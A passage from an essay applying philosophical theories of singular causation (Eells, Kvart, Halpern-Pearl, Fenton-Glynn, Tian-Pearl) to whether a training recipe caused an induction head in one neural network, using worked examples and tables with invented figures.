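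The lab could start the trajectory at step 0 with a probability of 0.70 and compare that with 0.20 under R0, but those are the averages behind the general claim. Starting branches from this network's initial weights under both recipes would be more informative. Perhaps 85% would form an induction head under R and 30% under R0. This result would be useful and specific to these initial weights, but it would again compare two recipes instead of two moments in training.

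The same is true of anything that stays constant during the run, such as the width of the network or the objective. A trajectory can show when M became likely, but not how much each of these constant causes contributed.

### What the branches leave out

Peressini takes the probabilities in a trajectory to be objective chances that lie strictly between 0 and 1 until the event occurs. Training is almost deterministic, so it involves hardly any chance of that sort. If a branch restores the checkpoint, the data order and the state of the random number generator, the probability of M is very close to 0 or 1 at every step.

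Glynn is sympathetic to the view that there can be chances between 0 and 1 in a deterministic world. Even so, someone has to decide which details to hold fixed, and the verdict can depend on that decision. Here is run 1 again, with different things left to chance in the branches (the numbers are invented):

| What the branches choose afresh | Just before | Just after |
|---|---|---|
| Data order and dropout | 0.20 | 0.55 |
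| Dropout only | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Nothing | 1 | 1 |

The repeated passages make a large difference with new data orders but almost none with the actual order, because that order happened to favour induction heads even without them. Another run could have the same first row but 0 and 1 in the last row, which would mean that the head depended entirely on the passages.

Eells' definition fits the last row. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that he holds the independent causes of the effect fixed, even if they come later than the event being examined. The order of the remaining data is such a cause, so a lab that redraws it departs from Eells. If the lab follows his definition strictly, every probability it gets is zero or one.

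The branched trajectory is still a useful compromise. It is more specific than P(M | R) because it keeps everything that happened in the first 1,000 steps, but less specific than the singular claim, which treats the whole seed as part of the case.

### The sliced golf ball

A golfer slices her shot badly, and the ball hits a tree and bounces into the hole. Slicing a ball makes it less likely to go in, yet this slice seems to have caused this ball to go in. The philosopher Deborah Rosen came up with the example, which she discusses in *In Defense of a Probabilistic Theory of Causality* (1978), and it has become a standard test for theories on which causes raise the probability of their effects.

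Eells considers the chance of a good shot at three moments. It is fair before the club meets the ball and poor at the instant of the slice. But the ball leaves the club on a path towards that particular tree, and Eells takes the chance to be higher then than it was at first. Eells therefore concludes that the ball went in because of the slice. Peressini gives numbers for a variant in which a squirrel bumps a rolling ball. The ball had a 0.25 chance of going in before the bump. Squirrels' bumps in general leave a chance of 0.05, but this one sent the ball towards the hole with a chance of 0.8.

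Something like this could happen in training. Suppose a garbled batch of text at step 3,000 disrupts the weights, and in general only 5% of runs with such a batch end with M. In this run, 25% of the branches from just before the batch end with M, and 80% of those from just after. Eells would say that M formed because of the garbled batch. This singular claim and the general claim that garbled batches tend to prevent M can both be true.

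Eells' verdict on the golf ball depends on a doubtful figure for the ball's chance of going in as it leaves the club. The ball still has to hit the trunk at just the right angle, so that chance may be only 0.10. If that is lower than the chance before the stroke, then on Eells' account the ball's going in, the counterpart of M, no longer happened because of the slice. Yet the ball takes the same path, off the same tree and into the same hole. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy questions whether our causal judgement would change with the probabilities in this way.

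The judgement isn't secure either. In *Do causes raise the chances of effects?*, Beebee (1998) describes a version in which a squirrel kicks away a ball that was heading for the hole, and a tree deflects it back in. She attributes the view that the kick caused the hole-in-one only to "some philosophers".

Glynn examines a different event, the ball hitting the tree. By then the ball is already going wide, so hitting the tree clearly raises the chance of a hole-in-one. Hitchcock, in *Do All and Only Causes Raise the Probabilities of Effects?*, still considers the slice but asks what we are comparing it with. The slice caused the hole-in-one compared with not swinging at all, but not compared with a clean hit, in which case we say that the ball went in *despite* the slice. Hitchcock thinks neither alternative is objectively the right one.

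His answer seems the best of these, and it explains what is odd about the random script. A before-and-after comparison contrasts what happened with a blend of everything that might have happened next, weighted by how likely each possibility was at the time. If a lab instead names a specific alternative and runs branches for it, the lab knows what it is comparing.

### Kvart's alternative

Igal Kvart also pays attention to what happens between cause and effect, but he uses it differently. He starts from the state of the world just before the cause C and compares the probability of the effect E with and without C. He then asks whether later events change the comparison. A later event D is an *increaser* if, once we take D into account, E is more probable with C than without it:

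$$P(E \mid C \,\&\, D \,\&\, B_C) > P(E \mid {\sim}C \,\&\, D \,\&\, B_C)$$

B_C is the state of the world just before C, and ∼C means that C doesn't occur. If C raises the probability of E from the outset, any trivial event can serve as D.

Increasers reveal causes that seem to lower the probability of their effects. Under the stopping rule in the previous section, R lowered the probability of M from 58% to 42% overall but raised it from 70% to 90% among long runs. If a run under R happened to be long, its length is an increaser, so R may be a cause of its induction head even though R lowered the probability of M at the start.

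An event can raise the probability of a mechanism (be an increaser) without causing it, because a later event may *reverse* the increase or *neutralise* it (reduce it to nothing). Suppose the passages raise the probability of M from 0.20 to 0.55, but at step 4,000 a fault wipes the attention heads and destroys the file of passages. The lab resets the heads to random weights and continues training on new text. From then on, the probability of M is 0.15 whether or not the model was ever trained on the passages. If M then forms, the passages didn't cause it, because the fault neutralised their contribution.

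Kvart ignores neutralisers that C itself caused, because C may work through them. In the earlier example, the passages promote induction heads only through a simpler head, so the simpler head neutralises the passages even though it is the means by which they work. Kvart's full condition is that C caused E if some increaser survives every reverser and neutraliser other than those that C caused.

The definition of a cause now mentions causes, but Kvart has a procedure for applying it with probabilities alone. To find out whether the passages caused the simpler head, the lab runs the same test on the passages and that head. If the test turns up another neutraliser, the lab tests that one, and so on. If the process never ends, C counts as a cause. In practice, a lab would eventually run out of money, since every round needs more branches. It would also miss any neutraliser it hadn't thought to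 test.

Hitchcock has a more general doubt about theories that follow probabilities over time. Two gunmen fire at a vase, each with a 50% chance of hitting it. The first hits and the second misses. The second shot raised the probability that the vase would break from 0.5 to 0.75, but it didn't break the vase. These theories can give the right answer if, at some moment before the vase breaks, the second bullet has no chance left of hitting or the first is certain to hit. Hitchcock objects that we know which shot broke the vase without knowing any such probabilities. That objection has less force for neural networks, where nobody can see the bullets and the probabilities may be among the few things a lab can measure. (Backup causes, which would have produced the effect if the actual cause had failed, raise a further problem that Eells (2002), in *Propensity trajectories, preemption, and the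 identity of events*, took up.)

### Where trajectories are most useful

Eells' comparison of a mechanism's probability before and after an event works best when the event happens at a definite step and could easily not have happened, such as a hardware fault, a garbled batch or an engineer's sudden decision. If the event is a scheduled switch, the lab should compare branches with and without it. The probability's trajectory within a run can't show whether the whole recipe caused the mechanism.

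A trajectory can also help find an event that nobody had thought of. Suppose 72% of the branches from step 2,000 end with M, and 97% of those from step 3,000 do. Something between those steps made the head more likely. The lab can start branches from step 2,500, see which half contains more of the rise, and repeat the search within that half. If most of the rise came in one jump, about ten rounds would narrow 1,000 steps to one, provided the lab has saved or can recreate the checkpoints. If the rise was gradual, the search will still end at some step, but the probability will hardly change there, so the lab shouldn't single that step out as the cause.

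## Which parts of a recipe were the actual causes?

Suppose a lab trains a network on repeated passages, from code in the first half of training and from web pages in the second, and the network ends up with an induction head. The lab wants to know whether the code, the web pages, or both produced the head. A probability trajectory doesn't help much, because the lab scheduled both sources before the run began.

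Under the *but-for test*, which courts also use, A caused B if B would not have happened but for A. So the code caused the head to form if the head would not have formed without it. In the notation for seeds, recipe R is a but-for cause of the head in the network with seed s, compared with R0, if M(R, s) = 1 and M(R0, s) = 0.

The but-for test gives the wrong answer when something else would have produced the effect without the cause. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Patricia has a terminal disease but dies of an accidental morphine overdose. She would have died anyway, so the overdose fails the test, yet nearly everyone would say that it killed her. Similarly, the code might have produced this network's head even though the web pages would have produced one without the code.

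### Structural equations

To handle such cases, computer scientists and philosophers describe the situation with *structural equations*. The lab's case needs five variables, each 1 for yes and 0 for no:

- C: the training data include the repeated code.
- W: the training data include the repeated web pages.
- F1: an induction head forms in the first half of training.
- F2: an induction head forms in the second half.
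- M: the finished network has an induction head.

Suppose that either source is enough to produce a head, but that a network which already has one doesn't form another. The equations are then

$$F_1 := C, \qquad F_2 := W \wedge \neg F_1, \qquad M := F_1 \vee F_2$$

where ∧ means "and", ¬ means "not" and ∨ means "or". The sign := shows that the dependence runs one way. Removing the code would stop a head from forming in the first half, but destroying that head wouldn't remove the code from the data.

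An *intervention* sets a variable to a chosen value. To work out its effects, we replace that variable's equation with the chosen value, leave the other equations unchanged, and solve the system again.

The *context*, written u, contains everything that the model takes as given. Here it includes the learning rate, the width of the network, the lab's decision to use both sources, and the seed. In *Causes and Explanations*, Halpern and Pearl (2013) put the dryness of the wood and the supply of oxygen into the context of a forest fire, so that a lit match definitely starts one. Including the seed in the context likewise makes the result of training definite. With another seed, the code might not produce a head, in which case F1 := C would be the wrong equation.

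Asking what would have happened without the code therefore means asking what would have happened without it *with this seed*. As Park, Yang and Icard (2026), in *Counterfactual spaces*, point out, structural models stipulate that the actual and the imagined situation share all their background noise. (It isn't always clear what keeping the seed amounts to when the data change, which matters for anyone who reruns the training.)

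Halpern and Pearl use general knowledge, such as that lightning can start forest fires, to decide what caused one particular fire. They define causes with equations that already describe causal influence, which may look circular, but they say they aren't trying to reduce causation to something else. A singular claim about a network likewise depends on general knowledge about training, but that knowledge has to be more detailed than "this recipe tends to produce M".

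### The Halpern-Pearl definition

Halpern and Pearl revised their definition of an actual cause in 2005, and Halpern (2015), in *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality*, simplified it. In his modified version, X = x is an actual cause of M = 1, relative to a model and a context, if it meets three conditions:

- **AC1.** X = x and M = 1 both actually happened.
- **AC2.** There is an alternative value x′, and a set H of other variables, such that M would have been 0 if X had been x′ while every variable in H kept its actual value.
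- **AC3.** X is minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it meets AC1 and AC2.

Writing h for the actual values of the variables in H, AC2 requires that

$$[X \leftarrow x',\; H \leftarrow h]\;\; M = 0$$

where the square brackets contain the interventions. X can be one variable or several together. If it is several, each of them is *part of a cause*. AC3 keeps out irrelevant additions. Without it, if dropping a lit cigarette caused a fire, then dropping the cigarette and sneezing would also count as a cause.

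If H is empty, AC2 is the but-for test, so a single variable that passes that test is always an actual cause. Halpern proves that this also holds for the two earlier versions of the definition.

In the 2005 version, AC2 instead lets the variables in H take values they didn't actually have, which makes it much easier to find a situation where M depends on X. To compensate, it also requires that M still be 1 when X has its actual value, any subset of the variables in H take their new values, and any subset of the variables outside H keep their actual ones.

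The words "any of" are new in the 2005 version. The 2001 requirement covered only the case in which all of H took its new values. Suppose that Ann loads Bob's gun, Bob never fires it, and Carl shoots a prisoner dead with his own gun. Under the 2001 version, Ann's loading the gun counts as a cause of the death, because it would have made the difference if Bob had fired and Carl hadn't. The 2005 version also covers the case in which Carl doesn't fire and Bob, as actually happened, doesn't either. The prisoner then lives even though Ann loaded the gun, so her action doesn't count as a cause.

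### Preemption

In the lab's run, C = W = 1. The equations give F1 = 1, F2 = 0 and M = 1. A head forms in the first half, so the web pages don't produce one. The table shows what various interventions would change.

| Intervention | C | W | F1 | F2 | M |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (the actual run) | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Remove the code | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Remove the code, hold F2 at 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
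| Remove the web pages | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The code fails the but-for test, because without it the web pages would have produced a head in the second half. In the actual run, no head formed in the second half, so F2 was 0. If we hold F2 at 0, M depends on the code, so the code is an actual cause under the modified definition.

The web pages aren't an actual cause. If we remove them and hold any of the other variables at their actual values, there is still a head from the first half. The code and the web pages together aren't a cause either, because the code meets the conditions by itself and AC3 rules out the larger set.

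The 2005 version gives the same verdicts. To show that the web pages caused the head, we would have to imagine a run without the code. In that run, a head would form only if the web pages were included, and it would form in the second half. But if we hold F2 at its actual value of 0, M is 0 even with the web pages, so they fail the further requirement.

Philosophers call this pattern *preemption*, because the code takes effect before its backup. The same equations describe two people throwing rocks at a bottle, one slightly ahead of the other. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports that almost all philosophers count the preempting event as a cause, but notes that Beckers and Vennekens disagree.

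The third row of the table is hard to carry out because the lab would have to remove the code, keep the web pages, and prevent a head from forming in the second half, perhaps by erasing any head that starts to form. That could easily disturb the rest of the network. The 2005 version allows an easier comparison, between training on the code alone and training on neither source.

### Overdetermination

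Now suppose that the lab mixes both sources into the data throughout training. Either would be enough, and neither gets in first:

$$M := C \vee W$$

This is *overdetermination*. Neither the code nor the web pages pass the but-for test, and this time there is no F2 to hold at 0. Under the 2005 version, each source is a cause because M would depend on it if the other were absent. Under the modified version, we can't remove one source while we test the other. M becomes 0 only if we remove both, so only the pair is a cause, and each source is part of a cause.

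Halpern sees merit in each result. Calling each source a cause is natural, but the modified version distinguishes this case from one in which the network needs both sources, M := C ∧ W. In that case, each source is a but-for cause and so an actual cause under every version.

In both the preemption and overdetermination cases, a network with this seed forms an induction head if it trains on the code, the web pages or both, but not if it trains on neither. So a lab that trained all four combinations with this seed, and looked only at the finished networks, couldn't tell whether the web pages had contributed anything in the run that used both sources. To find out, it would need evidence of what happened during that run.

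### Choosing the variables

The lab could also treat the whole recipe as one variable with four possible values: both sources, code only, web pages only, and neither. The actual recipe then passes the but-for test in both cases when the alternative is neither source. This makes "This recipe produced the induction head in this network" true, even though the web pages did nothing in the preemption case. AC3 only removes whole variables, so it can't remove the web pages from the cause.

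A singular claim that a recipe produced a mechanism can be true even if some parts of the recipe didn't help, because the claim is about the recipe as a whole.

Specifying what a cause is contrasted with restores some of the detail. In *A Proposed Probabilistic Extension of the Halpern and Pearl Definition*, Fenton-Glynn (2016) recommends testing condition AC2 with a specific alternative instead of any alternative that satisfies it.

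In the preemption case, with F1 and F2 still in the model, using both sources rather than only the web pages caused the head, since M becomes 0 if we remove the code and hold F2 at 0. Using both rather than only the code didn't cause it. The contrasts distinguish the sources even though the recipe is a single variable.

Splitting the recipe more finely creates a different problem. Suppose the code consists of 1,000 files, there are no web pages, and a head forms if the network trains on at least 600 of the files. No single file passes the but-for test. Under the modified definition, the causes are sets of 401 files, and every file belongs to many of these sets. This is accurate but adds no information beyond the threshold of 600.

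Adding variables can also change the verdict. Halpern shows this with a forest fire that both lightning and a dropped match were sufficient to start. In the training version, we add a variable B for "the web pages produce the head without any help from the code":

$$B := \neg C \wedge W, \qquad M := C \vee B$$

M still depends on the two sources in the same way, but we can now hold B at its actual value of 0. The code is then a cause of M and the web pages are not even part of a cause, so the case has changed from overdetermination to preemption.

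Halpern thinks this is right, because a modeller who includes B must care whether the code was involved. This reasoning is less satisfying for a neural network, where the question is what happened inside the network. A lab should add such a variable only if it stands for something the lab could find in the network or its checkpoints. F1 and F2 meet this condition, because the lab can check for a head halfway through training.

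### Verdicts that change with the model

The main objection to these definitions is that their verdicts depend on the choice of variables. We usually think that whether one event caused another is a fact about the world, not about somebody's model. Fenton-Glynn describes the common reply that X caused M if X counts as a cause in at least one *appropriate* model. One requirement, from Hitchcock, is that an appropriate model must not imply anything false about what would have happened. If the lab removed the code and no head formed in the second half, the lab would have to give up the equation F2 := W ∧ ¬F1 for this seed.

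This requirement rules out models that are wrong, but two accurate models can still give different answers. Suppose the data include 100,000 repeated passages of code and 60,000 repeated passages from web pages, and a head forms if there are at least k passages in total. This example is adapted from Halpern's, in which two companies poison the fish in a river, one with 100 kilograms of pollutant and the other with 60.

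| k | Causes in the 2005 version | Causes in the modified version |
|---|---|---|
| 120,000 | The code and the web pages | The code and the web pages |
| 80,000 | The code, and perhaps the web pages | The code |
| 50,000 | The code and the web pages | Only the two together |

Whether the web pages are a cause depends on how much code the lab could have used. If the only options were none and 100,000 passages, the web pages aren't a cause. If the lab could have used 50,000, they are, because they would have made up the shortfall. It is odd that an option the lab didn't take determines whether the web pages helped to produce this head.

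A related objection is that two situations can have the same equations although we judge them differently. Suppose a lab installs a safeguard that reverses any corrupted update, but no update is ever corrupted. Write G = 1 if the safeguard is on and N = 1 if there is no corruption. A head forms if there is no corruption or if the safeguard deals with it:

$$M := G \vee N$$

This is the equation for overdetermination with different variable names. The safeguard is a cause of the induction head under the 2005 version, and part of a cause, together with the absence of corruption, under the modified version. Most people would say that the safeguard did nothing. In the original philosophical example, a bodyguard puts an antidote into coffee that nobody has poisoned.

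Halpern (2008) concluded in *Defaults and Normality in Causal Structures* that "there must be more to causality than just the structural equations". He added a theory of defaults, or of what is normal. In the version he later developed with Hitchcock, an imagined situation must be at least as normal as the actual one before we may use it to show that M depends on X. To show that M depends on the safeguard, we have to imagine a corrupted update, which is abnormal, so the safeguard is no longer a cause. To show that M depends on the code in the overdetermination case, we only have to imagine ordinary data without repeated passages, so the code is still a cause.

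This works well for the safeguard but causes trouble in the preemption case. Suppose a train reaches a fork where both tracks lead to the station, and an engineer flips a switch that sends it down the right-hand track instead of the left. If the model has a variable for each track, we can hold "the train takes the left-hand track" at its actual value of 0, and flipping the switch then counts as a cause of the arrival. Halpern dismisses that verdict because a train that fails to take the left-hand track when the switch points left is abnormal.

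But if we treat the web pages as part of the context, the train case and the preemption case have the same equations. To show that the code caused the head under the modified definition, we have to imagine that the web pages fail to produce a head even though nothing stops them. If that is as abnormal as the wayward train, the code isn't a cause either.

A lab could try to measure how normal such a failure is. Fenton-Glynn mentions statistical frequency as one proposed standard, and the lab could find the frequency by training on web pages alone with many seeds. If this training failed to produce a head with half the seeds, the failure would be normal and the code would still count as a cause, but if it almost never failed, the code would not count. Whether the code produced the head in this network would then depend on how often web pages alone produce one in other networks, which is the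 kind of general fact that a singular claim was supposed to leave aside.

Appealing to normality seems more reasonable for assigning blame or credit, where what people usually do is clearly relevant. It seems inappropriate for explaining how a mechanism formed. Fenton-Glynn also reports that some philosophers doubt whether the definition needs to appeal to normality.

### Adding probabilities

The equations so far are deterministic because the context includes the seed. A lab that doesn't know what this seed would have done under other recipes can leave it out and work with probabilities over seeds. Fenton-Glynn, who published his earlier work as Glynn, adapts the 2001 version of the definition to such models. For the code, his conditions are:

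- **PC1.** The training data included the code, and M formed.
- **PC2(a).** For some set H of other variables and some values h′, the code makes M more probable when H has those values:

$$P(M \mid do(C{=}1, H{=}h')) > P(M \mid do(C{=}0, H{=}h'))$$

- **PC2(b).** The probability on the left stays above the one on the right even if any of the remaining variables also take their actual values.
- **PC3.** The cause contains nothing that is irrelevant to these probabilities.

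The symbol *do* marks an intervention. A storm is more likely given that a barometer points to "storm", but pushing the needle there by hand doesn't make a storm more likely. If we put the seed back into the context, every probability becomes 0 or 1, and raising the probability of M is then the same as making the difference to whether M forms.

Fenton-Glynn and Eells disagree about the following case, whose probabilities come from Fenton-Glynn's story of two rival gangsters who each order a police chief's murder. A lab has scheduled repeated web pages for the second half of training, and at step 1,000 an engineer decides on the spot to add repeated code as well. The code has a 0.9 chance of starting a partial induction head, but the heads it starts are fragile and only half of them become complete. A partial head from the code also prevents the web pages from starting one, even if it never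 becomes complete. If the code doesn't start a partial head, the web pages start one with probability 0.9, and that head becomes complete with probability 0.9.

The probability of M with the code is

$$0.9 \times 0.5 + 0.1 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.531$$

and without the code it is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. In the actual run, the code starts a partial head, which becomes complete.

Eells would look at the trajectory of M's probability, which falls from 0.81 to 0.531 when the engineer adds the code, drops to 0.5 once the partial head appears, and then rises gradually to 1. He would say that M formed *despite* the code.

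Under Fenton-Glynn's definition, the code is an actual cause. We put the web pages and the variable for whether they start a partial head in H. We keep the pages in the data and hold the variable at its actual value of 0. The probability of M is then 0.45 with the code and about 0 without it. If we also hold fixed that the code started a partial head, the probability with the code rises to 0.5, so PC2(b) holds as well.

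The web pages, by contrast, fail PC2(b) and so aren't a cause, even though they raise the probability of M from 0.45 to 0.531. They raise it because they might have started a head if the code had failed to. But they never started one, and if we hold that fact fixed, the probability goes back to 0.45.

Fenton-Glynn's verdict better describes the origin of this head, because the head grew out of the partial head that the code started. Eells' verdict is more useful for judging the engineer's decision, which made a head less likely. Eells' method also needs less information, since the lab can estimate the trajectory without knowing that partial heads exist. To apply Fenton-Glynn's definition, the lab has to identify the partial heads and estimate what would happen if the web pages couldn't start one.

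PC2(b) also rules out potential causes whose process didn't run to completion. Suppose that neither source starts a partial head in some run, and that one forms anyway for an unrelated reason. The code meets PC2(a), because it still raises the probability of M when we prevent the web pages from working. But it fails PC2(b), because it no longer raises that probability once we hold fixed that it didn't start a partial head. Fenton-Glynn argues that the rival account by Twardy and Korb wrongly treats the code as relevant in such a case.

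*Robot pouring*, a study of why a robot spills what it pours, applied his definition by estimating the necessary probabilities with neural networks, and used the results to choose better settings for the robot. That problem had a modest number of well-understood variables, but a training recipe can have a great many. The number of sets that might serve as H doubles with each additional variable, so 20 other variables give about a million sets.

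*A Computationally Feasible Framework for Causal Probabilistic Explanation* (Urbaniak, Witty and colleagues, 2026) avoids the full search by averaging over a random sample of these sets, which gives each variable a score instead of a yes or no. The sample may miss the one set that reveals the dependence. The method also needs a causal model that can generate counterfactual outcomes, and nobody has a good one for neural network training.

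### Is there one right definition?

Halpern doesn't claim that his definition is the right one. He knows of no convincing way to argue that any definition is, and thinks the most anyone can do is show that a definition is useful. The history of the subject supports this view, because people keep finding new counterexamples to new definitions.

One example is Hitchcock's 2001 definition, which requires the effect to depend on the cause along a single path when everything off that path is held at its actual value. Suppose the repeated code produces two induction heads in different layers, and M requires only one. Without the code, neither head would exist and M would be absent, so the code passes even the but-for test. But when we test the path through either head, we hold the other in place, and M no longer depends on the code. Hitchcock's definition therefore excludes an obvious cause.

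Even if someone finds a definition that handles every known case, it may not be enough, because people use causal language for several different relations. Fenton-Glynn suggests that calling one event "positively relevant" to another could mean that it raises the other's probability overall, that it does so along some route, that it does so along a route that ran to completion, or that it was an actual cause. For the partial heads, the code fits all of these descriptions except the first. An engineer deciding whether to add code to the next run needs to know whether it raises the overall probability, while a researcher studying where this head came from needs to know the actual cause.

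When a lab is explaining a single network, its definition of "cause" often matters less than it seems. In the overdetermination case, the network trained on both sources throughout, and either alone would have been enough to produce the mechanism. Given those facts, calling each source a cause or only part of one adds no information about the network.

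## Do success rates settle what happened in one network?

In the fictional lab, induction heads form in 70% of runs under R and 20% of runs under R0. Suppose somebody picks one of the 70 networks that formed a head under R and asks whether the repeated passages produced that head. The success rates support the general claim that R tends to produce M, but it isn't obvious how much we can infer from them about this one network.

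### Either claim can hold without the other

The general claim doesn't guarantee the singular one. Suppose this network's first few hundred training steps happened to contain no repeated passages but plenty of recurring names, and the names produced a complete induction head before the first repeated passage appeared. R raises the probability of M by 50 points, and this network trained under R and has M, but the passages didn't produce its head.

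The singular claim can also be true when the general claim is false. In the earlier mixed case, R lowers the probability of M at the high learning rate from 40% to 30%. Those rates are compatible with five seeds in 100 forming a head only under R, as long as 15 others form one only under R0. In each of those five networks, the passages made the difference, even though anyone who wants induction heads at that learning rate should leave them out.

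In Sober and Papineau's symposium *Causal Factors, Causal Inference, Causal Explanation*, the philosopher Elliott Sober discusses Harry, who smoked and had a heart attack. Smoking could have caused the heart attack even if smoking protected some other people, and something else could have caused it even if smoking raises the risk.

Two cases can have the same probabilities and get different causal verdicts. Hitchcock compares a story by I. J. Good with one by Nancy Cartwright. In Good's story, Moriarty is about to push a boulder at Holmes, with a 90% chance of killing him. Watson gets to the boulder first and pushes it in a random direction, which cuts the chance to 10%, but it kills Holmes anyway. In Cartwright's story, a gardener sprays a poison oak with a defoliant that cuts its chance of surviving the month from 90% to 10%, and the plant survives. We say that Watson's push caused Holmes's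 death, but nobody would say that the spray caused the plant to survive. From a similar pair of cases, Sober tentatively concludes that probabilities alone can't define singular causation.

Hitchcock thinks the difference lies in the unstated alternatives. We compare Watson's push with nobody pushing the boulder, in which case Holmes would almost certainly have lived. The gardening story has no alternative in which the plant would almost certainly have died. If we add one, such as a 99% effective spray that the gardener rejected as too expensive, it becomes natural to say that choosing the *90%* spray caused the plant to survive. A claim about training avoids this ambiguity if it names R0, but it still doesn't specify which seeds R makes a difference to.

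### Is one level more basic?

Philosophers have three main views of how the two levels are related.

David Lewis and Daniel Hausman think that general causal claims generalise over singular ones. "Smoking causes cancer" then means that, in general, people's histories of smoking cause their cancers. The claim can be true even if smoking doesn't cause cancer in most smokers. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares it to "mosquitos carry the West Nile virus", which is true although most mosquitos don't carry it. Hausman (2010), in *Causal Generalizations and Agency*, argues that only events can be causes and effects. Properties and kinds of events aren't events, so if a claim that one kind causes another is true, particular cases must make it true.

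David Hume, John Stuart Mill and Carl Hempel held the opposite view, that singular claims are true because general ones are. On their view, if Chris's smoking caused his cancer, that is partly because smoking causes cancer. Eells thinks neither kind of claim is more basic than the other.

Michael Scriven gave an example that is hard for Hume's side to explain. You reach for your cigarettes, knock over an ink bottle and stain the carpet. Your reaching for the cigarettes caused the stain, but reaching for cigarettes doesn't generally cause carpet stains. The sliced golf ball raises the same difficulty. Donald Davidson can answer it because his version of the view requires only that *some* description of the two events brings them under a law, and we needn't know which. "A hand struck an open ink bottle above a carpet" is closer to such a description than "somebody reached for a cigarette".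 Elizabeth Anscombe objected that Davidson gave no reason to believe there is always such a law.

A neural network's training recipe and seed together almost determine the result. But a law that covers only this recipe with this seed doesn't help explain the head, because it applies to hardly anything besides this run and doesn't distinguish the parts of the recipe that mattered from those that didn't.

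Eells' own example, which resembles Hitchcock's uranium, makes trouble for Lewis and Hausman. Drinking a quart of plutonium causes death although nobody has ever done it, so there are no singular cases to generalise over. (Hume's definition does badly here too. If causation is only a matter of one kind of event always following another, then in the absence of any drinkers it is just as true that plutonium causes immortality.)

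Hausman makes Eells his main opponent, and there is a natural reply to the example on Hausman's behalf, which is that a generalisation can cover possible cases as well as actual ones. If anyone did drink a quart of plutonium, it would kill them. This reply suits training recipes particularly well. In the notation for seeds,

$$P(M \mid R) - P(M \mid R_0) = \text{average over } s \text{ of } \big[M(R,s) - M(R_0,s)\big]$$

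Each term on the right is about one seed, even if nobody has trained a network with it. R's gain of 50 points is therefore the share of seeds that form a head only under R, minus the share that form one only under R0. If we count possible runs as well as actual ones, the general claim summarises facts about single runs.

But a summary loses information, since the gain of 50 points could be 50 minus 0 or 60 minus 10. So Eells could be wrong about which level is basic and still be right to warn that we can infer "very little (if anything)" about one level from causal claims about the other. Kleinberg and Mishra (2010), in *The Temporal Logic of Token Causes*, are more optimistic. They report no consensus among philosophers on how the levels are related, but think a general relationship can make a particular cause likely without guaranteeing it.

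### How likely is it that R made the difference?

Sober proposed the Connecting Principle, a rule for applying general knowledge to a particular case. If C and E have both happened, the support for the claim that C caused E equals the average amount by which C raises the probability of E. For the lab, the support is 0.70 − 0.20 = 0.50. Kleinberg and Mishra use a version of the rule to rank the possible causes of an event. If they don't know whether a candidate cause occurred, they multiply its support by the probability that it did.

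This may be a reasonable way to rank rival causes of the same event, but it doesn't measure the probability that a given cause made the difference. Suppose again that a recipe yields M in 8% of runs, compared with 1% under R0. The rule gives the recipe a support of only 0.07. But in 100 seeds, the recipe yields eight heads and R0 yields one, so at most one of the eight would have formed anyway, and at least seven depend on the recipe.

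Sober chose the difference over the ratio because a factor that raises a probability from 0.25 to 0.75 seems more powerful than one that raises it from 0.001 to 0.003. The difference is the right measure if we want to know how much the factor adds to the effect's frequency in the population. But if the factor was present and the effect occurred, the chance that the effect depended on the factor is at least two thirds in both cases.

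That chance is the *probability of necessity*, or PN. For recipes, it is the share of the runs that used R and have M that would have lacked M under R0:

$$PN = P\big(M(R_0,s) = 0 \mid M(R,s) = 1\big)$$

Tian and Pearl (2013), in *Probabilities of Causation*, also define a *probability of sufficiency*, which is the share of R0 runs without M that would have had M under R. They regard necessity as a concept for specific events and sufficiency as one for general tendencies.

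The probabilities of necessity (PN) for several causes of one outcome can add up to more than 1, as Dawid, Musio and Murtas (2017) point out in *The Probability of Causation*, so PN doesn't measure a cause's share of the credit. If a network needed both the repeated passages and long training to form its head, each would have a PN of 1.

### Why the rates give only a range

A randomised comparison of R and R0 doesn't usually determine PN, but Tian and Pearl prove that it must lie within these bounds:

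$$\max\left(0,\ \frac{P(M \mid R) - P(M \mid R_0)}{P(M \mid R)}\right) \le PN \le \min\left(1,\ \frac{P(\text{not } M \mid R_0)}{P(M \mid R)}\right)$$

Dawid and colleagues show where the bounds come from with a table. Here is their table adapted to the lab, where x is the unknown share of seeds that form a head under R but not under R0:

| | M under R0 | No M under R0 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
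| M under R | 0.70 − x | x | 0.70 |
| No M under R | x − 0.50 | 0.80 − x | 0.30 |
| Total | 0.20 | 0.80 | 1 |

The success rates fix the totals, so x determines the other three shares. None of them can be negative, which means x must be between 0.50 and 0.70. PN is x divided by 0.70, so it is between 0.71 and 1.

Counting gives the same result. R0 yields a head with only 20 seeds in 100, so at most 20 of R's 70 heads would have formed under R0, and at least 50 would not. R0's 20 successes could also all fall among the 30 seeds with which R fails, in which case none of R's 70 heads would have formed under R0.

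So we can conclude from the rates that R probably made the difference in the chosen network, but we can only put the probability within a range. Tian and Pearl prove that these bounds are the tightest possible without further data or assumptions. A larger experiment of the same kind would estimate the two rates more accurately, but it would still leave a range.

The original example in Dawid and colleagues is a trial in which 30% of people with headaches recover after taking aspirin and 12% recover without it. Those two numbers are enough for someone deciding whether to take an aspirin. But a person who took one and recovered can conclude only that the aspirin caused the recovery with a probability between 0.6 and 1.

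A recipe can have a high success rate even when most of its successes don't depend on it. Suppose M forms with 90 of 100 seeds under R and with 60 under R0. At least 30 of the 90 heads formed under R depend on it, and at most 40 do, because R0 fails with only 40 seeds. The probability of necessity (PN) is therefore between 0.33 and 0.44, so any given head would probably have formed without the repeated passages. The probability of sufficiency is at least 0.75, because R produces a head with at least 30 of the 40 seeds where R0 fails. An engineer who wants induction heads should use R, but she shouldn't assume that any particular head formed because of it.

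Sometimes the bounds on PN exclude nothing. Holmes has a 10% chance of dying from Watson's push and a 90% chance from Moriarty's, so if we compare the two pushes, PN could be anything from 0 to 1. The poison oak example has the same numbers and therefore the same range. If we instead compare Watson's push with no push, Holmes would almost certainly have lived without it, so PN is close to 1.

### Using what else we know about the network

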